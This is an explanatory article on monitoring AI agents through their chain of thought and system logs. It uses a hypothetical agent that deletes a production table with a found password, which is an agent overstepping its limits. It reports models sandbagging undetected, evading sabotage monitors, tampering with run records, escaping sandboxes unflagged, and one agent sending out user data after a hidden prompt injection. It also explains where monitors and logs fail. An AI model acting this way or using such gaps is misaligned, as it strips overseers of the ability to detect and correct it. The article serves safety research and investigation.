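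Faithfulness, by contrast, fell significantly in 11 of the 15 variants in the same experiment. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by how much a model's chain of thought helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. It fell mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. One still named blood glucose as the main risk factor for diabetes, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose. An investigator could find such an explanation sensible and still be wrong about what the model would do with the next patient.

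Each of OpenAI's tests covers one kind of behaviour, and models may recognise that they are in a test. The results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

### The score

OpenAI's score for a monitor is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. Xiong and colleagues give the simple form:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The score is the true positive rate (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of good runs that it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and leaves 90% of good runs unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is hardly better than guessing.

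Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. If it chooses the hinted option in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for at least 40 of every 60 such answers, or two-thirds. Bürger and colleagues use the same minimum. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in half of the hinted answers has an adjusted true positive rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.667, or 0.75.

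The adjustment is sensitive to chance. OpenAI's researchers sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If the true rate is 20% in both cases, the two measured rates will still typically differ by about ten percentage points, and about half the time the difference will be positive and look like an effect of the intervention. The original study kept every problem with a positive difference, so it partly penalized monitors for missing influences that didn't exist.

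In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets, the code for the score and a correction for this noise. The correction splits the samples for each problem, using 60% to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the other 40% to calculate the score. Many problems pass the first step by luck, and using separate samples for the score keeps that luck from inflating it.

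The correction overturned one of the study's apparent findings. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. The samples suggested that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and that many of its wrong answers were ordinary errors. With the new method, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the released tests and the same two-stage method to compare Beam with another open-weight model, so developers outside OpenAI can now publish comparable figures.

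### From a score to 100,000 runs

A monitor with a g-mean² of 0.72 can still raise mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor has the rates in the example. It catches 80 of the bad runs and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the 99,900 good runs, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Of the 10,070 flags, only 80 are right, or about 0.8%. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

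The score doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. Three monitors with the same score can create very different amounts of work:

| True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 90 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.72 | 0.999 | 0.72 | 72 | 100 | 42% |

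The last monitor is by far the most useful for a company that wants people to review every flag, although it misses the most misbehavior. Anyone choosing a monitor for live use therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

False alarms matter less when flags are easy to handle. Korbak and colleagues point out that software can ask the model for another action when a monitor flags the first. A company can also pass flagged runs to a second monitor. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 64 bad runs and 999 harmless ones, so about 6% of the remaining flags would be right. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both monitors would read the same text and a misleading passage might cause both to err.

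Each extra filter also discards some real cases. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the published figures for this reason. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of these pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

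### When the run is already known

An investigator at the ticket company knows of one deletion and has one chain of thought to read, so the rarity of bad runs no longer counts against the evidence.

The probability that a flag is correct depends on the odds before the flag. The example monitor is eight times as likely to flag a bad run as a good one (0.8 against 0.1), so a flag multiplies the odds by eight. Among the 100,000 runs, the odds that a given run is bad start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to 8 to 999, or a probability of about 0.8%. In another case, investigators might think the agent is equally likely to have made a mistake or to have knowingly used a production password. If a monitor could distinguish these explanations with the same error rates, a flag for knowing use would raise the odds from even to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

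Somebody has to measure a monitor's error rates for each question it is used to answer, because a monitor that is good at detecting deletions may be poor at distinguishing a mistake from a knowing violation. A factor's absence from the reasoning is even harder to interpret. In the thyroid experiment, the reasoning almost never cited the patient's sex, whether or not it had affected the answer, so its absence from any one text was very weak evidence that sex hadn't affected the answer.

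Resampling with and without the word "tidy" can show how often it leads to a deletion, but not that it caused this particular one. Bürger and colleagues explain that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because even an irrelevant change to the prompt can make two runs diverge.

Investigators can also question the agent further, with the original run still in its prompt. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made models easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and monitors that saw only the model's reply gained less, which is another reason to give little weight to an agent's confession. The ticket company would need the provider's help to read the new chain of thought in full.

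## What the chain of thought leaves out

The ticket company's agent may have deleted the table for reasons that don't appear in its chain of thought. The engineer's word "tidy" might have made it more likely to delete things. It might have worked out which server it was on but not written that down, perhaps even deliberately. Researchers study these possibilities with experiments in which they know the cause of an agent's behavior beforehand and check whether the chain of thought includes it.

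### Influences that models don't mention

In the oldest version of the experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

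In many later tests of monitors, researchers instead tell a model to carry out a harmful side task, or give it a reason to hide something, and then see whether a monitor notices. The model may write about the instruction itself, which makes the monitor's job easier than it would be without one. Duzan and Stickland (2026) directly compared cases with and without such instructions in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*.

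In each test, the researchers start with a task on which the model has a stable preference, such as choosing between two flights. They then add a detail unrelated to the stated criteria, such as a passing remark that people have criticised one airline's labour practices, and see whether the model changes its choice. In the implicit version, the prompt includes the detail without any instruction about it. In the explicit version, the researchers keep the same task and detail but instruct the model to act on the detail and conceal that it did so.

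The study tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task. A monitor built on GPT-5 read their reasoning and was given the exact detail to look for. The table shows the share of changed decisions in which the monitor detected the detail's influence. For the last column, the models also had a standing instruction to concentrate on what matters and set background details aside, the kind a developer might write in good faith.

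| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with an instruction to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Models revealed their misbehavior more often when the prompt had told them to keep it secret. So tests in which researchers tell a model to misbehave secretly may overstate how well monitoring works on an agent that has no such instructions. The implicit versions of three of the four tasks scored 0.16, 0.18 and 0.49 on the g-mean² scale, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's own suite of evaluations. The fourth, the library task, scored 0.81.

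The last column is the most awkward for companies. In the everyday choices, an instruction to focus on practical factors cut detection of the influence in the models' reasoning to 5% but barely reduced how often they switched. Among the ratings, detection fell from 46% to 9% for job candidates and from 42% to 5% for medical triage, where the irrelevant details included a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. An investigator should therefore read the agent's standing instructions before drawing conclusions from what its reasoning omits. If the ticket company's scaffold includes an instruction to stick to technical considerations, the absence of "tidy" from the chain of thought is even weaker evidence.

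In the library task, however, models nearly always mentioned the detail that had changed their choice. This exception matters because the task is the closest of the four to what the ticket company's agent does. Perhaps choosing a library invites a discussion of pros and cons, and a colleague's preference or an ethical worry fits naturally into one. An agent deciding whether to drop a table may not write such a discussion.

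Duzan and Stickland also tested whether influences that take more work to process leave more traces. They broke a single fact into a chain of facts and scattered the links through the prompt, so that a model had to connect them before the fact could affect its choice. For the details they could rewrite this way, detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the argument that necessary reasoning tends to appear in the chain of thought, although the monitor still missed about half of the changed decisions. Stronger models also needed longer chains of facts. Six links were enough for most models to write out the connections, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed fifteen.

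The study may underestimate or overestimate how much monitoring can catch in practice. A better monitor, or one with access to the model's internal activations, might catch more, although people who labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts agreed with it 88% of the time. For the Claude models, the monitor had only summaries of the reasoning. An investigator at the ticket company, however, has no list that identifies "tidy" as the word to look for.

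Some influences come from the model itself rather than the prompt. Duzan and Stickland cite a 2026 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that models' own values covertly bias their answers. An investigator can't remove a value from the model as simply as they can remove "tidy" from the prompt and run the agent again.

### Reasoning without writing

Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that hard enough tasks force a model to write down its reasoning. Their argument depends heavily on how hard a task must be for this to happen. Researchers estimate this by preventing a model from writing any steps and finding the hardest problems it can still solve, with difficulty measured by the time a skilled person would need.

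In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's December findings. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time the models took.

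*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an independent attempt at the same measurement on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with outer limits of 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, leaving few hard problems to measure it with. The post cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone, so the 40-minute figure is best treated as approximate.

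Even the low end of that range is well ahead of expectations. *Think Fast*, the earlier study that the test suite comes from, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that unwritten reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Some of Astra's largest improvements are on puzzles and look-up tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which are the tasks where a model should most need to write things down.

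The 40-minute result comes from competition mathematics and doesn't convert directly into minutes of scheming on a server. A model that can solve a problem without writing may also write anyway when allowed to. But the result changes what an investigator can infer from a short chain of thought. Suppose a careful engineer would need ten minutes to compare the connection string with a list of servers and realise that it belonged to production. If a model could do only six minutes' worth of work without writing, and that limit carried over to servers, a chain of thought that didn't include the comparison would suggest that the agent never made it. With a limit of 40 minutes, the agent could have made the comparison without writing any of it down.

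Why did the limit rise so quickly? OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces much of the ability to pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

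Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were picking at random from four options each time, and if it gives them 50%, its perplexity is 2. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

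draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that the two are strongly correlated. This is uncomfortable, because lowering perplexity is the whole aim of pretraining. A developer can't avoid the side effect by leaving out some optional step.

OpenAI found that some changes in model architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover points to a report by The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times before producing a token. In the earlier example of a 500-step task, a 100-layer model that looped through its layers five times could, in principle, finish the task before writing anything.

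OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but direct measurements also showed a decrease in Astra's monitorability. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decrease is probably not just a result of Astra writing less.

### Control over what the model writes

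To hide its reasons, an agent would need some control over its reasoning text. In March 2026 there was fairly good evidence that models lacked that control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with a rule about the reasoning, such as thinking only in lowercase letters. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the rule.

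Leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They understood the rules, and often wrote that they were breaking one before continuing to break it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control weakened as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI told models that someone was monitoring them, their scores rose only slightly.

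OpenAI concluded optimistically that a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise it either. But it acknowledged that following a user's style rule is different from hiding a bad intention of one's own, and said it didn't know why models had so little control over their reasoning or whether that would last. It recommended using the test as an early warning.

OpenAI reported in its safety overview of Astra that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides one train of thought inside text about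 something else.

AISI found a similar trend when it asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, 凤凰网科技 reports, but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models that were explicitly instructed, and has no figures for how often anything similar happens in real use. The tests show that models can leave content out when told to, but investigators of a particular incident would need other evidence that the agent had done so.

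In OpenAI's March tests, reinforcement learning was associated with less control, but the November study by Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the March result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Still, further training is not a reliable way to keep control low.

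A model that controls its reasoning better is not necessarily harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares how well 12 models followed rules about their reasoning with how well a monitor could read them on six of OpenAI's evaluations. The strength of the relationship varied with the rule and the evaluation. A model's score for avoiding certain words is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a monitor would catch it misleading a user about unfinished work, for example.

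Models can also change what they write because they suspect someone is reading it. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. This is a problem for anyone questioning an agent after an incident, because the agent can tell from the questions that it is being watched.

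Other evidence, some of it from Astra, suggests that an agent's reasoning can reveal its misconduct. OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, and that their reasoning in these cases was still transparent. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself. An agent that can hide its reasons may still state them openly while it does something wrong. An investigator can therefore use an admission in the reasoning, but learns little from not finding one.

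### Can anyone measure faithfulness?

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the cause or gave the instruction, so they knew what the text should contain. Investigators of a real incident don't know this. The available faithfulness scores don't support general statements that would help them, such as that a given model's explanations are right nine times in ten.

One such score is the one that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, which rates a chain of thought by how much it helps other models predict a model's answers. The other models guess once without the chain of thought and once with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, the score is

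$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the guesses are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 76% with it, the reasoning has supplied 16 of the 40 percentage points that were missing, and the score is 40%.

This is a sensible measure of how useful an explanation is, but it mixes up the honesty of the explanation with the consistency of the model's answers. Much of what looks like lost honesty is randomness in those answers. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a question only 70% of the time. No explanation can then raise the accuracy of the guesses above 70%, so in the same example even a perfect one would score only 25%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated this ceiling for their three original models and found it between 64% and 73%, while the actual scores were 30% to 38%. Across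 their trained variants, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in the length of the reasoning (0.46). On the diabetes questions, one model's consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

In the same study, one training method shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 42% without lowering its score. Another shortened it by 65%, and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Monitorability mostly held up too, so a developer who shortens reasoning to cut costs doesn't necessarily have to give up performance or monitorability.

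A high score would not prove that the stated reason is the real one. Suppose again that the ticket company's agent actually looks for the word "archive" in a table's name, but always says its reason is that the table has had no new rows for a year. In most databases, the tables with "archive" in their names are also the ones that nobody adds to. The false reason would therefore predict the agent's behaviour very well until the agent came across a table that had "archive" in its name but was still getting new rows.

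Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment avoids this problem by removing one detail at a time and counting how often the diagnosis changes. But they acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by describing every detail in the record as influential. The experiments in their paper also took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, so a ticket company with one deletion to explain is unlikely to pay for anything similar.

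Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty either. In their study of security flaws, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activations whether its reasoning contained a given step, such as tracing how data moves through a program. Given one text with the step and one without, the probes would have ranked the pair correctly 84% to 98% of the time, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, so the probes may have detected what it was reading, and the result can't show that the written step produced the answer.

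A reader's failure can also be mistaken for a gap in the text. In that study, the jury of models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with exactly the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the jury scored about 0.15. When required to quote evidence from the code for each point, the jury made the opposite error and accepted almost nothing.

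Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes a claim about a chain of thought should attach a short statement to it. The statement names the property in question and the kind of text examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the ticket company, the claim might be that the agent mistook the production server for the test server. The statement would mark the link from the written reasoning to this reading of it as supported by the text, and the link from the model's computation to the written reasoning as assumed. The claim is still worth making with these labels, and readers can see which part of it would need an experiment.

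### Training models to reveal more

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also do the reverse. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. The idea comes from information theory, where the mutual information between a text $C$ and an output $Y$, given a prompt $X$, is

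$$I(C;Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone who has read only the prompt thinks the agent is equally likely to delete the table or to ask the engineer first, so their uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning makes them 90% sure the agent will delete the table, their uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, and they have gained about 0.53 bits of information. If they still think the two actions are equally likely, they have gained no information about which one the agent will take, even if the reasoning is fluent.

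The method needs no monitor during training, which matters because a model trained against a monitor can learn to write text that satisfies the monitor while it continues to misbehave. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models that had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had trained against a monitor, and one had trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, and monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

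This is the best available evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but it has two gaps. First, *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's active attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Second, the training rewards information about the output, which may not include the reasons an investigator is looking for. For example, "I will now delete the table" is very informative about the deletion but doesn't explain why the agent chose it. Bakker and Anwar also report some improvement in faithfulness, but live monitors seem likely to benefit more than investigators.

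They also separate three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the information, it may contain the information in a form that people and other models can't easily follow, or it may be clear and complete but the monitor still gets it wrong. Better monitors can fix only the last. The unmentioned influences in Duzan and Stickland's study and the unwritten calculations of GPT-6 Astra look mostly like missing information, which is the hardest of the three to repair after an incident.

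### Further ways to lose oversight

AISI anticipated several of these changes before it measured them. For the May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities, and set out how oversight might weaken. By December they had results from testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

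Training can make a model's chain of thought less readable even when the developer doesn't want that. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds a cause that doesn't involve monitors: rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants. It also lists others that researchers have raised. Developers may accidentally let the chain of thought influence the grade, or the habits a model learns for its graded answers may spread to its reasoning, since the same model writes both.

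Taylor and colleagues also consider memory and learning. Today's agents mostly keep notes and exchange messages with other systems in words, which an investigator can read. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their own weights between sessions. In the ticket company's case, the agent that deleted the table might have changed by the time anyone noticed the table was missing. Resampling would then test the changed agent instead of the one that deleted the table, a problem that logging more text could not solve.

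White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activations, are the obvious fallback. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some live products, but more advanced techniques are still experimental. *Loss of Oversight* says the field is not mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and worked on OpenAI's reassuring study in March 2026, took a similar view when Astra came out. The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" by the trend and as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

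Researchers differ over how much of the decline developers can prevent. In its November study, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, and AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Bakker and Anwar think developers may be able to preserve monitorability by training for it directly. These positions are compatible if developers are willing to pay for the extra training and it works in the largest models, but so far the public evidence that it works comes from research models, not from anything like Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

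Outsiders need figures from the developers to follow any of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators, so that independent evaluators can track the trend and developers have more reason to preserve monitorability. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Such figures would also help investigators, because how much the ticket company can infer from a gap in its agent's reasoning depends on how much that version of the model could do without writing. Only the provider was well placed to measure that before the deletion.

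## What system logs record and what they miss

The production server recorded that the account "deploy" deleted `sales_archive`, regardless of what the ticket company's agent left out of its reasoning. Other programs and machines also logged the command as it travelled from the laptop to the server. Each entry covers only what the program or machine that wrote it could detect, so an investigator has to piece the entries together.

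### Five layers

The table lists each layer's entry for the deletion, starting with the layer closest to the agent. We assume that a firewall separates the office from the database servers and that a central directory service checks database logins.

| Layer | Sample entry | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold trace, on the laptop | `14:03:20.1 execute_tool shell, trace=7c1e, span=b2, parent=a9, "psql ... DROP TABLE sales_archive"` | The scaffold received this tool call during run 7c1e |
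| Operating system, on the laptop | `14:03:20.2 exec psql, pid=5121, parent=5120, user=engineer` | A database client started under the engineer's login |
| Network, at the firewall | `14:02:40.2 allow 10.0.4.17:51322 to 10.0.9.2:5432, 6 kB` | The laptop exchanged data with the production server |
| Identity and access, at the directory service | `14:02:40.3 login accepted, account=deploy, from=10.0.4.17` | Someone or something at the laptop's address had the password for "deploy" |
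| Target service, on the database server | `14:02:40.5 deploy@10.0.4.17:51322 DROP TABLE sales_archive` | This command deleted the table |

The scaffold entry follows the naming rules of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. A trace covers a whole job, and a span covers one operation within it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model, named after the operation and the model. Axiom, a company that stores logs, documents the pattern for tools as `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name.

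These conventions still have "development" status, and their field names change. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and every later release, up to 1.41, made other changes. An investigator who searches for only one of these two names could miss every run logged before or after an upgrade.

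A scaffold trace also contains only what the scaffold's developers chose to expose. If the agent had put the deletion in a script and run it, the trace entry might contain only the script's name, though the operating system would still record the database client starting. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing agents on Linux, notes that background processes and scripts created during a run can cause activity that never appears in such a trace.

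### Joining the layers

Entries are easiest to connect when they share a trace identifier, a number that the scaffold generates at the start of the run (7c1e in the example) and attaches to every operation. Each span also has its own number and the number of the span that started it, so software can arrange the operations in a tree. In the example, b2 is the shell command and a9 is the model call that requested it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the same three numbers when one agent delegates work to another, along with both agents' identities and the permissions they used.

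The identifier reaches the outer layers only if each program passes it on. Web services often do this in a request header. The ticket company's database client doesn't, so 7c1e appears only in the first row of the table. Many databases accept a short label with each connection and copy it into their logs, and the company could have the scaffold use the identifier as that label. But the agent writes its own shell commands and could drop or replace the label, so a database entry without an identifier might still come from an agent.

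Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries another way. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this without changing the agent's software. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One probe copies the text passing between the agent and its model at a point on the machine where the text isn't encrypted. Another records events such as programs starting, files being opened and network connections being made.

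AgentSight links the two streams using three kinds of evidence. It tracks which process started which, from the agent down to the last program. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. It also checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the response appear in later system calls. All three would connect the ticket company's agent to the database client. An investigator could then trace the connection beyond the laptop by its port number, 51322, which appears in both the firewall's entry and the database's.

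AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by 2.9% on average. In one demonstration, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model correctly judged that the merged events didn't fit the agent's task. But Zheng and colleagues report case studies and no error rates. If several agents were working on one machine, timing and file names could match by coincidence, and the study doesn't measure how often this would happen.

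Later tools try to make the links firmer. *Agent-Warden* attaches each process's history to the kernel's data about that process, and also tracks files. This could help when an agent writes a script that an unrelated program runs an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (2026) also puts causal labels in the kernel, and *ExecWeave* (2026) traces execution across several layers.

### Actions that look routine

Even when joined, the five entries don't show why the agent deleted the table, and they don't make the deletion look unusual. The "deploy" account may drop tables with every software release. The deletion was wrong because the engineer had asked for work on the test database and the finance team still used the table. The request is in the transcript. The finance team's use might appear in a log of database reads, but many companies don't keep one because reads are so numerous.

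Logs can also omit people's reasons. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document outside a firm after someone clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. The log shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account. It can't show whether the user read the address or understood what the agent was about to send. The ticket company's engineer approved all shell commands in advance, which reveals even less about what the engineer thought the agent would do.

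A monitor that reads only actions is limited by the same gaps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-deployment tests, including one of this kind of monitoring. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The figure for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, was 32%.

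These percentages exclude refusals, which makes sense for judging how well the monitor handles an agent that tries to escape. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and made an attempt in the other 36%, so it got out unflagged in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is therefore not the chance that Mythos 5.2 escapes when told to. The test also can't show how often a model would try without instructions, and the version tested was a pre-release with its safeguards switched off.

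An attempt also counts only if the model both gets out and avoids an alarm, so a more capable model could score higher partly by getting out more often. The monitor did catch nearly all of the cases that required the most complex actions, which suggests that a long series of unusual steps can still be detected. The ticket company's agent, however, needed only three ordinary commands to find the password, list the tables and delete one.

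### Shared and borrowed accounts

The identity layer should establish who acted, but several people and programs share the "deploy" account. If the engineer had typed the same command by hand, the firewall, the directory service and the database would have recorded the same things. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credentials, no downstream log can distinguish the two. Only the laptop's process records could show whether the scaffold or the engineer's terminal started the database client.

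Using one person's credential can be worse than using a shared one, because the log then records the agent's actions under that person's name. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in its grading rules. An agent finds a colleague's access token in a file marked "do not share", uses it to submit code, and reports back without mentioning whose identity it used. The submission appears under the colleague's name. Under these rules, admitting afterwards to having used the token doesn't excuse the agent.

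It can also be unclear who is responsible for an action when every account is legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that work for several people while the company keeps no record of who requested each task. When agents pass work to one another, each may present a valid identity to the next even though nobody can trace the final action back to the task a person authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an attribution gap.

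*AI Identity* (2026) points out that agents are non-deterministic, so an investigator can't tell from behaviour which one acted. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own account, linked to a named owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says mature standards already provide the technology for this, so the fault lies with organisations that don't use it.

A separate account would not have been enough at the ticket company, because the agent switched to a password it had found. Besides unique identifiers, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that have a limited scope and lifetime, that the agent cannot transfer, and that cloud platforms tie to their intended environment. If the "deploy" password had worked only from the company's deployment server, the directory service would have rejected it from the laptop,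 and the log would show a failed login instead of a missing table.

### Holes in the record

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A service that keeps one trace in 100 at random has a 99% chance of discarding the one containing the deletion. Some services instead keep the traces with errors or long delays. Such a rule might keep the trace if the rejected password counts as an error. But if each tool call had its own trace, the rule would then keep the harmless failed login and discard the quick, successful deletion.

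Other logs keep every entry but leave out details. Software may cut off long commands, or its designers may never have made it record the information that matters. Zhao examined AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent identity, and found that its seven minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. At the ticket company, an entry with only those fields could show that the agent asked to drop a table, but not which one.

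Agents often run in temporary environments that are automatically deleted when the job ends, along with any logs inside. A log stored on the same disk as a database would also disappear if an agent deleted the disk.

Ordinary design choices in a scaffold can leave entries out of its logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding scaffold, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call and saved a transcript that omitted both the reply and the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 transcripts looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected an argument. SWE-agent never ran those calls, so they were missing from server logs too, and an investigator could not learn from either record what the model had first tried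 to do.

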